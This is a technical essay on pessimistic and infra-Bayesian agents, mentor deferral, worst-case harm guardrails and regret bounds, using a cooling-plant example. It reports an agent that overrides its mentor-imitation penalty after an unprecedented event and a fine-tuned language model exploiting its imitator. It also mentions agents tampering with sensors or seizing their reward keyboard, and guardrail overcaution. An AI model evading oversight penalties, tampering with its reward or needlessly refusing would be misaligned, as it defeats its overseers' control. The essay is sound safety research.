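Keeping the old setting is safer, but it stops the agent from learning. Suppose the utilities in the table are monthly, a failure under M3 loses only that month's output, and one month with the new setting reveals which of M1, M2 and M3 is true. The agent could try the new setting for a month and go back if it fails. Over a year this plan yields 1,200 under M1, 840 under M2 and 550 under M3, while keeping the old setting yields 720, 660 and 600. Maxmin over these three models keeps the old setting, because 600 is more than 550. A longer horizon makes no difference, because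 the trial always loses 50 under M3. The agent therefore never runs the trial, even though it forgoes 40 every month if M1 is true. As Cohen and Hutter note, researchers sometimes make agents optimistic to encourage exploration, and pessimism has the opposite effect.

If a failure were permanent, the trial would be much harder to defend. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. An untried action might lead to either, so the agent cannot safely try it or ignore it. If the agent tosses a coin, it has an even chance of losing almost everything, so its expected shortfall from the best policy over T steps is about half of T, and no rule can guarantee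 a smaller one.

Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically resets it. Some give the agent a policy it already knows is safe. The remaining option is to let it ask someone who knows more.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy to which it can hand any decision. At each step, the agent does the following:

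1. It uses β to select its most probable world models, as before, and finds the policy with the best worst-case value over them. Call this value Y.
2. It draws one world model at random from its posterior. From a second posterior it draws a mentor model, which is a hypothesis about how the mentor chooses. Call the value of that mentor's policy in that world X.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
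4. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. It updates its mentor models only on the steps where the mentor acts.

To apply this rule to the original three models of the cooling plant, divide the utilities by 100 and treat the row for Ask as the value of handing over to the engineer. With β = 0.97 the set contains all three models, and the best worst case among the agent's own actions is 0.50, from Old. X is 0.90 with probability 0.80, and then exceeds Y by 0.40, which is more than Z one time in five. X is 0.60 with probability 0.15, and then exceeds Y by 0.10, which is more than Z one time in twenty. Under M3, X is below Y. The probability of asking is therefore

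0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.1675,

or about one time in six. Under plain maxmin with this way of building the set, the agent never asked at any β.

If M4 is also in the set, Y is 0 and the agent always asks for help instead of doing nothing. To stop these requests from going on forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive number. A designer can arrange this by scoring even a ruined plant slightly above 0. The first positive reward then rules out M4. Under this assumption, Y is 0 only a finite number of times, with probability 1.

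### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1. The first is that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. If μ is the true environment, π^β the agent's pessimistic policy and π^m the mentor's policy, then

lim inf of [ V(π^β, μ) − V(π^m, μ) ] ≥ 0,

where both values start from the agent's current history. The second result is that the probability of asking approaches 0.

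The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some pair of a world model and a mentor model keeps its weight and keeps predicting more reward than the agent achieves, by at least some fixed amount. The probability that the agent asks the mentor would then stay above some positive number. In each run of questions, the agent observes what happens when it follows the mentor for the next k steps, so its predictions for those steps become accurate. If the extra reward came within those steps, the agent's pessimistic policy would already be collecting it. So the predicted gain must lie more than k steps ahead, for every k. But the agent discounts the future, and with γ = 0.9 everything more than 50 steps ahead is worth at most about 0.005. As k grows, the gain must therefore fall below any fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption.

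The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and averages 0.75. For any value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whereas a perfect imitator would keep choosing tails half the time.

Cohen and Hutter have no comparable theorem for complex environments, but they suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given the evidence those people have seen. They guess that this happens very often, and an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit such patterns.

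### The bound on unprecedented events

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of explosion. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice, at any point in its life, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior weight on the true environment, and c is the prior weight on a modified copy of that environment, divided by w. The copy is identical to the true environment until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever.

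In the proof, the copy and the truth make the same predictions until E happens, so Bayes' rule keeps their weights in the ratio c. The weight on the truth is also unlikely to fall far, and the probability that it ever drops to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. The inverse of this weight behaves like the price of a share from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it at that point.

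The models outside the agent's set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the set must include the copy whenever the copy's weight is above 1 − β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it under maxmin. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor decides. The agent can therefore cause E only if the weight on the truth falls to (1 − β)/c. This is a fraction (1 − β)/(c × w) of its prior value, and the probability of such a fall is at most the same fraction.

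The same kinds of models that protect the agent also stop it from acting. The agent can keep them in the set because it can defer.

The required β is extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 1 per cent limit on the chance of causing E needs

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. With β = 0.97, the formula gives an upper limit of 3,000 on a probability, which is no limit at all. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could make all the decisions for an initial period, after which the weight on the truth might be much higher. If it reached 0.5, 1 − β could be one in 200,000.

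The value of c depends on how long a description of E has to be. Under a common kind of prior, each extra bit of computer code halves a model's weight. A c of 0.001 then allows about ten bits for describing E and the switch to zero reward. If the description took 100 bits, c would be about 10^−30, and 1 − β would have to be about 10^−34. The theorem covers catastrophes that nobody has described, but it gives useful protection only against those that could be described briefly. A program must also be able to check for E quickly enough for the copy to belong to the agent's class of models.

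The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so at the same β the agent will also avoid harmless events that have never happened before and are equally easy to describe, such as a record day's output. The mentor has to cause such an event first. If rewards continue afterward, the copy in which the event ended them is refuted, and the agent can then cause the event too. If the engineer would never try the new setting, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never try it either.

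### What the theorems assume

All these results assume realizability, which means that the agent's world models include the true environment and its mentor models include the mentor's true policy. If w is 0, the safety bound guarantees nothing. The performance results are also asymptotic, so a designer cannot tell from them how long the agent will take to match the engineer. Calculating the posterior is intractable for any class of models rich enough to make realizability plausible. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

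Plaut and colleagues also criticize the guarantee for comparing the agent and the mentor from the agent's current state. An agent that had already entered Hell would still satisfy the guarantee, because no policy could do better from there. The safety theorem reduces this worry for simple catastrophes and large β, but the performance theorem alone does not address it.

The mentor is also a weak point. The bound excludes events that the mentor causes, so it protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. Even a mentor who meets that condition might not spot danger in someone else's plan. For example, an engineer who would never cause a complicated failure by accident might still approve a sequence of actions that leads to it.

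### Why a learned copy of the mentor is not enough

Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to train a model to imitate the mentor, then penalise the agent for departing from the imitation. Developers have often used such a penalty, based on KL divergence, when fine-tuning language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it gives little protection in new situations if the imitator is a Bayesian with a rich class of models.

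The proof uses the same device of a copy that changes after an event. For every model of how the mentor behaves, the class contains another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximises reward from then on. If describing this change takes 20 extra bits, the second model still has at least about one millionth of the first one's weight when the event occurs, because the two have made the same predictions until then. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total penalty of only about 20 bits, however long it runs. The possibility of such a change, which a pessimist would treat as a reason to hold back if it could not exclude it, here reduces the penalty for doing what the mentor would never do.

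More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues show that as data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly. When they fine-tuned a language model, it exploited the imitator's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but this is also intractable in its ideal form.

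### A guarantee for a fixed number of steps

Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a fixed number of steps by adding an assumption about similarity. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do instead of using maxmin. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, though it also asks at random now and then so that it keeps learning.

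They assume that the mentor's choice in one situation works nearly as well in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T steps both the number of questions and the agent's shortfall against the mentor grow roughly as

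T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks for help both approach 0. The comparison starts the agent and its mentor from the same point, so the agent fails if it enters Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven. The environment may also have infinitely many states.

The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. A cooling plant with ten relevant sensor readings would therefore have to ask its engineer about half of its decisions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure similarity perfectly. They suggest that starting with some data could reduce the number of questions.

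### When an agent has reason to ask

These agents ask because their designers built in a rule for asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines when an agent would itself judge it best to defer. The agent tries to serve a person's preferences, which it learns from their choices. It can act at once, defer to the person, or do nothing. It always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person sometimes errs, it stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

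For example, suppose the agent is certain that an action is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, and the engineer wrongly blocks good actions one time in ten. Asking the engineer is then worth 9, so the agent acts without asking. Now suppose the agent thinks the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, and the engineer also wrongly approves bad actions one time in ten. Acting is then worth 4 and asking is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the agent asks.

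A maxmin agent that considered both values possible would do nothing. Doing nothing has a worst case of 0, while asking has a worst case of −2 because the engineer might approve a bad action. An agent that is pessimistic about an action can thus become pessimistic about its adviser too. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this because it uses the worst case to judge only its own policies, not the mentor.

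Benavoli and colleagues also show that a person can look less rational than they are. Someone who has to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. An agent that reads these choices as errors will have less reason to defer to the person, so people should be able to say when they cannot compare the options.

### Using the worst case only to veto

A second way to avoid paralysis is to let the agent choose by expected utility and use the worst case only to block harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail for this purpose in 2024. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If even the most worried member puts an action's risk below some limit, the true risk must be below it too.

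The committee consists of the models in the agent's α set, which grows as α falls. If w is again the prior weight on the truth, and

α < δ × w,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ max over m in the set of [ probability of harm under m ].

The proof again relies on the weight on the true model being unlikely to fall far. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight never drops below δ × w. Since α is smaller than δ × w, the true model then always stays in the set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true model's.

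With w and δ both at 0.01, α must be below 0.0001. This is far less extreme than the one in ten million that Cohen and Hutter's agent needed, because no factor c appears. But the designer must provide data about harm so that every model can assign it a probability, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers harms that nobody has specified.

Suppose the new setting has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the cooling plant under M1, 5 per cent under M2 and 90 per cent under M3. For the other two actions, the chance is never above 5 per cent. The guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the plant under any model in the set. With α = 0.05, the set includes M3, so the guardrail blocks New. The agent then compares Ask and Old by expected utility and asks the engineer. Maxmin over the same three models would keep the old setting, because it ranks actions by their worst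 case, while the guardrail uses the worst case only to rule actions out.

This does not prevent paralysis entirely. If M4 enters the set, the guardrail blocks every action, because each one appears certain to wreck the plant. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit such overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help solve it.

A small α also gives some protection against tampering. Suppose one model defines harm as what really happens and another as what the sensors record. While the sensors work, both models predict the same data, so a small enough α keeps both in the set. If interfering with the sensors counts as harm under the true model, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the wrong model will fit the data better. Cohen and Hutter make a similar but informal argument about an agent that could seize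 the keyboard people use to enter its reward. If its set includes a model in which reward depends on whether those people are satisfied, the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is low.

### The exploding-bandit test

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a *bandit* problem, a simulated slot machine whose ten arms were the actions the agent could choose. The agent could see which of ten features each arm had. A hidden reward vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, so there were 1,024 possible vectors. The agent started by treating them all as equally likely and learned from the rewards, which varied randomly around each arm's average.

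The reward threshold for an explosion was about the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if an explosion occurred or the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers tried several limits on the probability of an explosion and compared four guardrails.

| Probability of harm that the guardrail uses | Result |
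|---|---|
| The true one, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| The average over the posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| The highest in the α set | Almost no arms allowed at very small α, frequent deaths at large α |
| That of one model, chosen for a high product of posterior weight and harm | About as cautious as a very small α |

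A limit of 0.1 on the risk of each action was unsafe even for an agent with perfect knowledge. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would die with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. A limit on each action's risk must therefore account for how many actions the agent will take.

The theorem does not cover the intermediate values of α that did about as well as averaging over the posterior. Each vector had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail allowed almost nothing. In this problem, the agent could not have both a strong guarantee and a useful amount of reward.

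The test puts the worst-case guardrail at a disadvantage because the experimenters drew the hidden vector from the same uniform prior that the agent used, which made averaging over the posterior as well calibrated as it could be. The case for using the worst model is strongest when the prior is badly wrong, as in the two-armed experiment with infra-Bayesian agents, where a misplaced prior greatly hurt performance. A fairer comparison would also include episodes in which the agent's prior was wrong.

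### Comparing harm with a safe default

Later proposals build the guardrail around a system called a Scientist AI, which makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies a worst-case test to the meaning of harm as well as its probability. The guardrail can block an action if the estimated risk passes a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. It can also reject questions about scenarios with a probability close to zero, because estimates that depend on them are unreliable. These rules make the system safer but also give it more reasons to refuse.

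*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a guardrail that compares the risk of harm if a prediction is released with the risk if it is withheld. The guardrail measures both risks in *log-odds*, log[p/(1 − p)], and withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the risk by a threshold amount or more. A rise in risk from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70, whereas a rise from 50 to 51 per cent adds only 0.04. The guardrail takes its probabilities from the predictor's estimate of the posterior average, so it does not search for the worst model.

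A designer could apply the same comparison to each model in a worst-case set. M4 would then block nothing, because the plant is lost under M4 whatever the agent does. If the default were the old setting, M3 would still block the new one. The agent would always be permitted to take the default action, because it adds no risk compared with itself.

The agent's choice then depends on the default. If leaving the plant uncooled has a 95 per cent chance of wrecking it, the new setting looks like an improvement even under M3, where the chance is 90 per cent. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice. It calls for a separate analysis of the threshold where abstaining carries its own risk, and adds that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

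Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of 30 actions adds 0.1 to the log-odds, a risk that started at 1 per cent ends at about 17 per cent, although no single action looked alarming. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the whole course of deployment. The limit on each release does not ensure that an ideal predictor behind their guardrail would stay within this second limit, so they have to assume it. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors together hide a serious harm. It shows that this is unlikely if such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not strongly favour them. It does not cover mistakes caused by missing data.

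A cautious agent's default can be to slow down rather than stop. In a driving experiment in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), agents trained in a world with no obstacles on the road, then encountered some there. Most agents trained without caution kept driving at full speed. The cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their reward models scored a collision on the road like one in the ditch. In other tasks, the cautious agents could ask for help, and they almost never tried to when none was available.

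This suggests that the cooling agent should ask an engineer when one is on duty and otherwise keep the old setting. The designer still has to check how long the plant can run safely on the old setting, because that is how long the engineer has to reply.

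## Learning when no single model is true

The guarantees for mentors and guardrails assume realizability, which rarely holds for an agent that works among people and other machines. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism around a weaker assumption. It requires only that at least one of the agent's hypotheses be right about the part of the world it describes, which may be a small part.

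### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the idea with an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis implies nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which might come from a process that no computer can predict. An infra-Bayesian agent represents it as the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

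A Bayesian could spread a prior over this set, but that would produce a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits. If those predictions are wrong, they can spoil what the agent learns about the even bits. Suppose a Bayesian gives equal weight to two models. In the first, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. In the second, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Suppose also that every even bit is actually 0 and every odd bit is actually 1. Each pair of bits then has probability 0.5 under the first model and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 under the second. After 100 pairs, the second model has about 2,200 times the weight of the first. The Bayesian now gives only about a 0.6 probability that the next even bit will be 0, although every even bit so far has been 0.

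A third model that combines the better half of each would solve this case. But a complicated world has many parts, and every combined model still has to predict all of them. The hypothesis about the even bits avoids this problem because it makes no predictions about the odd bits.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) suggest in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a household robot might use hypotheses of this kind. The robot can learn fixed probabilities for how a plate moves when pushed, but it may be able to predict only a range of possible behaviour for the people in the room, partly because they may react to what it did earlier.

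### A prior over hypotheses

The agent gives each hypothesis h a weight w(h), as a Bayesian would. If C(h) is the set of models that h allows, the agent chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of { sum over h of w(h) × [ min over m in C(h) of V(π, m) ] }.

The formula averages over hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. It reduces to the Bayesian rule when every C(h) has one member, and to plain maxmin when there is only one hypothesis. It is equivalent to maxmin over one large set of priors, where each prior assigns every hypothesis's weight to a single model from that hypothesis. The offset update lets the agent learn from observations without abandoning its original plan.

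Suppose the cooling agent has two hypotheses. The first is that the plant suits the new setting, so that M1 or M2 is true. The second allows M1, M2 or M3, and has weight q. The values of the three actions are

New: 70(1 − q), Ask: 60 − 20q, Old: 55 − 5q.

The agent picks New if q is below 0.20, Ask if q is between 0.20 and one third, and Old if q is above one third. Setting q = 1 gives plain maxmin over the three models.

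A designer can assign probabilities to hypotheses even when none of them fully describes the world. One way is to start with detailed models that are too complex to compute, then replace each with a looser description that the model satisfies. The probabilities also determine how much the designer cares about doing well if a particular hypothesis is true. The learning results below hold for every hypothesis in the agent's class, so they do not depend on getting the probabilities right.

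### Why the agent does not expect disaster everywhere

Someone who planned for the literal worst case would have to allow for a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to do this. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it cannot learn.

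Hypotheses under which the agent is doomed whatever it does also have no effect on its choice. If a coolant leak that ruins the plant is a separate hypothesis, it adds 0 to the value of every action, so the ranking depends only on the other hypotheses. Under plain maxmin, the same leak made it impossible to rank the actions.

But this can make the agent less careful. Suppose q is 0.25 in the cooling example, so the agent asks the engineer. If the designer now adds the leak to the models allowed by the second hypothesis, the worst case under that hypothesis becomes 0 for every action. The hypothesis no longer affects the choice, and the agent switches to New. By allowing for a disaster that nobody can prevent, the designer has removed the agent's protection against the avoidable harm in M3. To affect the choice, a hypothesis has to be narrow enough that some actions do better than others in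 its worst case.

The prior also deals with the models that caused paralysis, in which one particular action leads to disaster. If the agent has such a model for every action and weights them equally, they largely cancel out. If one model has much more weight than the others, the agent avoids the action that leads to disaster in that model. But Cohen and Hutter's agent avoided causing unprecedented events because it kept models of unlikely disasters in its set. An infra-Bayesian agent that gives these models little weight loses that protection. Infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem of having no true model, which is largely separate from the problem of avoiding irreversible mistakes.

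### When the worst case points the wrong way

Assuming the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open can still be a mistake, especially when results are already worse than chance. Suppose a diagnostic program chooses among five possible faults and is right only 10 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so most changes to the program would probably improve it. Someone offers the agent using it a replacement that nobody understands. If the agent's only hypothesis leaves the new program's accuracy open, the agent assumes an accuracy of 0 and keeps the bad program.

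The agent can avoid this problem by choosing a fault with a fair five-sided die, which makes it right 20 per cent of the time whatever the fault is. It could also give some weight to the hypothesis that the new program is no worse than guessing. The objection is stronger when the agent cannot randomise and has no such hypothesis. The unknown facts are often unrelated to the agent's goals, and an agent that assumes the worst about them will turn down changes that would help on average.

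Worst-case reasoning can also lead an agent to take wasteful precautions. Under a hypothesis where a hidden process can do more harm when more energy is available, the agent has a reason to burn fuel just to keep it from that process. The agent's prior limits this waste. If burning the fuel leaves the agent 50 units worse off under its ordinary hypothesis and 10 units better off under the hostile one, it burns the fuel only if the hostile hypothesis has a weight above five sixths.

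Kosoy uses the worst case within each hypothesis, rather than the best case or something in between, because it gives the agent a guarantee. If the world satisfies a hypothesis that the agent can learn, the agent will eventually get at least the utility that the hypothesis guarantees. An agent that assumed the best case would have no comparable lower bound.

### Regret against the maxmin value

To state this guarantee exactly, we need a suitable definition of regret. Suppose the agent acts for T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A hypothesis M gives each action a a set M(a) of allowed distributions over what happens next. The worst expected reward from a is

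f(M, a) = min over p in M(a) of [ expected reward from a under p ].

The *maxmin value* of M is the highest f(M, a) over all actions. An environment is *consistent* with M if, after every history, the distribution that follows each action a is in M(a). Nature may change its choice from round to round and may respond to anything the agent has done. The regret of policy π against M is then

max over environments θ consistent with M of [ T × (maxmin value of M) − expected total reward of π in θ ].

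The benchmark here is what the agent could have guaranteed if it had known from the start that M was true, whereas the minimax regret rule for single decisions compares an action with the best one available under each model.

For a Bayesian, the usual regret guarantee applies only if the exact environment is in the model class. A maxmin regret guarantee requires only that the environment be consistent with some hypothesis in the class. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because a loose description and a more detailed one can both fit the environment. If the agent's regret against each true hypothesis grows more slowly than T, its average reward will eventually come close to or exceed the highest of their maxmin values. If only very loose hypotheses are true, the guarantee still holds but is weak.

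A two-armed problem from Aryal and colleagues shows both the strength and the weakness of this benchmark. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets new probabilities within these ranges at every step. The agent can guarantee the maxmin value, an average of 0.4 per step, by always choosing the second arm. If the first arm's probability is actually 0.7 throughout and the second's is 0.4, this agent forgoes an average of 0.3 per step, yet its maxmin regret is zero. It never switches, because a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look better and then lower its probability of reward.

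The designer can improve on this by adding a narrower hypothesis, under which the first arm pays with a probability of at least 0.6 in every round. An agent with low regret against both hypotheses must then raise its average reward to about 0.6 if the narrower one is true. If it is false, the agent can still fall back on 0.4. So whether an infra-Bayesian agent learns from experience depends on whether its hypotheses connect past rewards with future ones.

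Appel and Kosoy point to planning problems in which regret against the best fixed action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their measure, maxmin regret, avoids this exponential growth because its benchmark is less demanding.

### Learning in imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds on this kind of regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses among arms. Each arm has a fixed set of distributions over outcomes, and the agent does not know which set belongs to which arm.

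One example is an agent that sets a city's traffic lights each day. People from one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average, while the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and even how the lights are set. Traffic on a third road has its own fixed average. Each hypothesis gives values for these two averages and leaves the split open. The agent therefore has to learn only two numbers, and can then choose the settings that keep waiting times lowest under the worst split.

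Standard methods do not fit this problem. Some assume that each setting always produces the same distribution of traffic, which is false if drivers change their habits. Others let conditions change but assume that waiting times depend on the settings in some regular way. That assumption can fail if drivers all switch routes when a red light exceeds a certain length.

Kosoy's algorithm works as follows:

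1. It keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the evidence.
2. It finds the hypothesis in this set with the highest maxmin value, and the arm that achieves that value.
3. It plays this arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially.
4. It drops the hypotheses that fit the average poorly and returns to step 2.

The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic when choosing between them, so it explores in ways a purely pessimistic agent would not. It discards a false hypothesis unless the outcomes keep matching it, in which case the agent receives about as much as the hypothesis guarantees.

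Over N rounds, the regret is at most of order √N, ignoring logarithms, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. If the hypotheses are far enough apart in a particular sense, regret grows only logarithmically with N. The constants in these bounds depend on the number of unknown parameters and the shapes of the sets.

To prove the bounds, Kosoy assumes that each hypothesis fixes certain averages exactly, like the total number of trips. Hypotheses that only give a lower or upper limit can be much harder to learn. In one family of problems with D-dimensional arms, the lower bound on regret approaches order

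N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)).

For D = 11 this is N^0.8, and for D = 101 it is N^0.98, so the average shortfall hardly shrinks as N grows. Nature can give nearly every arm its worst reward without revealing which hypothesis is true. The agent therefore learns little until it tries an arm close to the right one, and when there are many dimensions, most arms are far from it. This is a serious limitation because a designer often knows only that some quantity will stay above or below a threshold.

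### Bounds for robust decisions

Appel and Kosoy generalise these results to any class of hypotheses that assign a set of distributions to each action. Their method has one part that makes predictions and another that chooses actions.

The first part works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's prediction whenever it lies outside the set that the hypothesis allows. The algorithm chooses predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the market kept making predictions outside a true hypothesis's set, that hypothesis's bettor would profit steadily. But no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so there is a limit on the total prediction error, measured by a squared distance between each prediction and the set. For n hypotheses and a failure probability of δ, the limit is log(2n/δ). With 1,000 hypotheses and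 δ = 0.05, this is about 10.6, however many rounds the agent plays.

The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm yields at least 0.7 on average. If the market predicts 0.9 and the arm actually yields 0.8, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. The pessimist profits from such errors, which forces the market to correct them.

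The second part considers the hypotheses that would be hard to distinguish from the market's current prediction and chooses an action at random, with probabilities that minimise the largest regret across those hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on the overall regret are not tight, but they are close enough to show roughly which classes allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1.

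The most relevant application for AI agents is a planning problem that the agent faces repeatedly. Each of T episodes has H steps, and there are S states and A actions. A hypothesis gives a set of distributions over the next state and reward for each step, state and action. Earlier work on robust planning often assumed that each set was a ball around a known model, or one that the agent could learn by training in a simulation. Here the agent has to learn the sets from the real environment. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

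H × √(S³ × A × T),

compared with an earlier bound of order

H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3).

The new bound grows with T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), so it is smaller for large T. The improvement in H comes from an added assumption that caps an episode's guaranteed reward at 1. If we remove the extra factor of H from the earlier bound to allow for this, and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller once T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 50 million episodes with ten states and five actions. In episodes of ten steps, the average shortfall would then be at most about 0.1 per episode.

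The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order √T in this setting. They cite an efficient method for a similar game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, which may not exist when the opponent stands for whatever the agent cannot model.

These bounds also assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the bandit problems, the set of distributions for an arm does not depend on what the agent did earlier, and in the planning problem every episode starts afresh. A bad choice therefore cannot lower the reward the agent could guarantee in later rounds. A small average regret does not protect an agent that might wreck its plant on the first day.

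### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, checked their code by giving the agent a single distribution instead of a set. The agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In their experiment with safe and risky worlds, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also sometimes lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but it had no prior on whether the world was risky and judged each arm by the worse of those two cases. Regret here means the shortfall against an agent that knew everything about its world, a stricter standard than the maxmin value. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most.

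| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent that wrongly put the risk at 1 per cent still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent when it explored more by using *Thompson sampling*, which draws a model at random from the posterior and acts on it. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent almost always avoided the better arm to guard against a trap that was rarely there.

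### How wrong the prior had to be

The size of the misinformed Bayesian's error matters, but Aryal and colleagues do not report it. The figures that follow are derived from the results in the table.

In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 40 corresponds to 100 pulls. In risky worlds, the highest regret in the table is 960, or 9.6 per pull over 100 pulls. If c is the chance of a catastrophe per pull, the trapped arm's average reward is 0.7 − 1,000c and the other arm's is 0.3. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 1,000c − 0.4 to regret, and setting this equal to 9.6 gives c = 0.01.

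The catastrophe rate supports this figure. A loss of 1,000 never occurs in a safe world, so a Bayesian agent that suffers one knows the world is risky and stops pulling the trapped arm. An agent that kept pulling the arm until its first catastrophe would have one within 100 pulls with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The reported rate was 65 per cent.

Suppose a Bayesian agent gives weight q to the risky world. It values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the trap when q is above 0.04. The threshold is the same if the agent doesn't know which arm pays better. In that case, it prefers the arm more likely to pay better when q is below 0.04 and the other arm when q is above 0.04.

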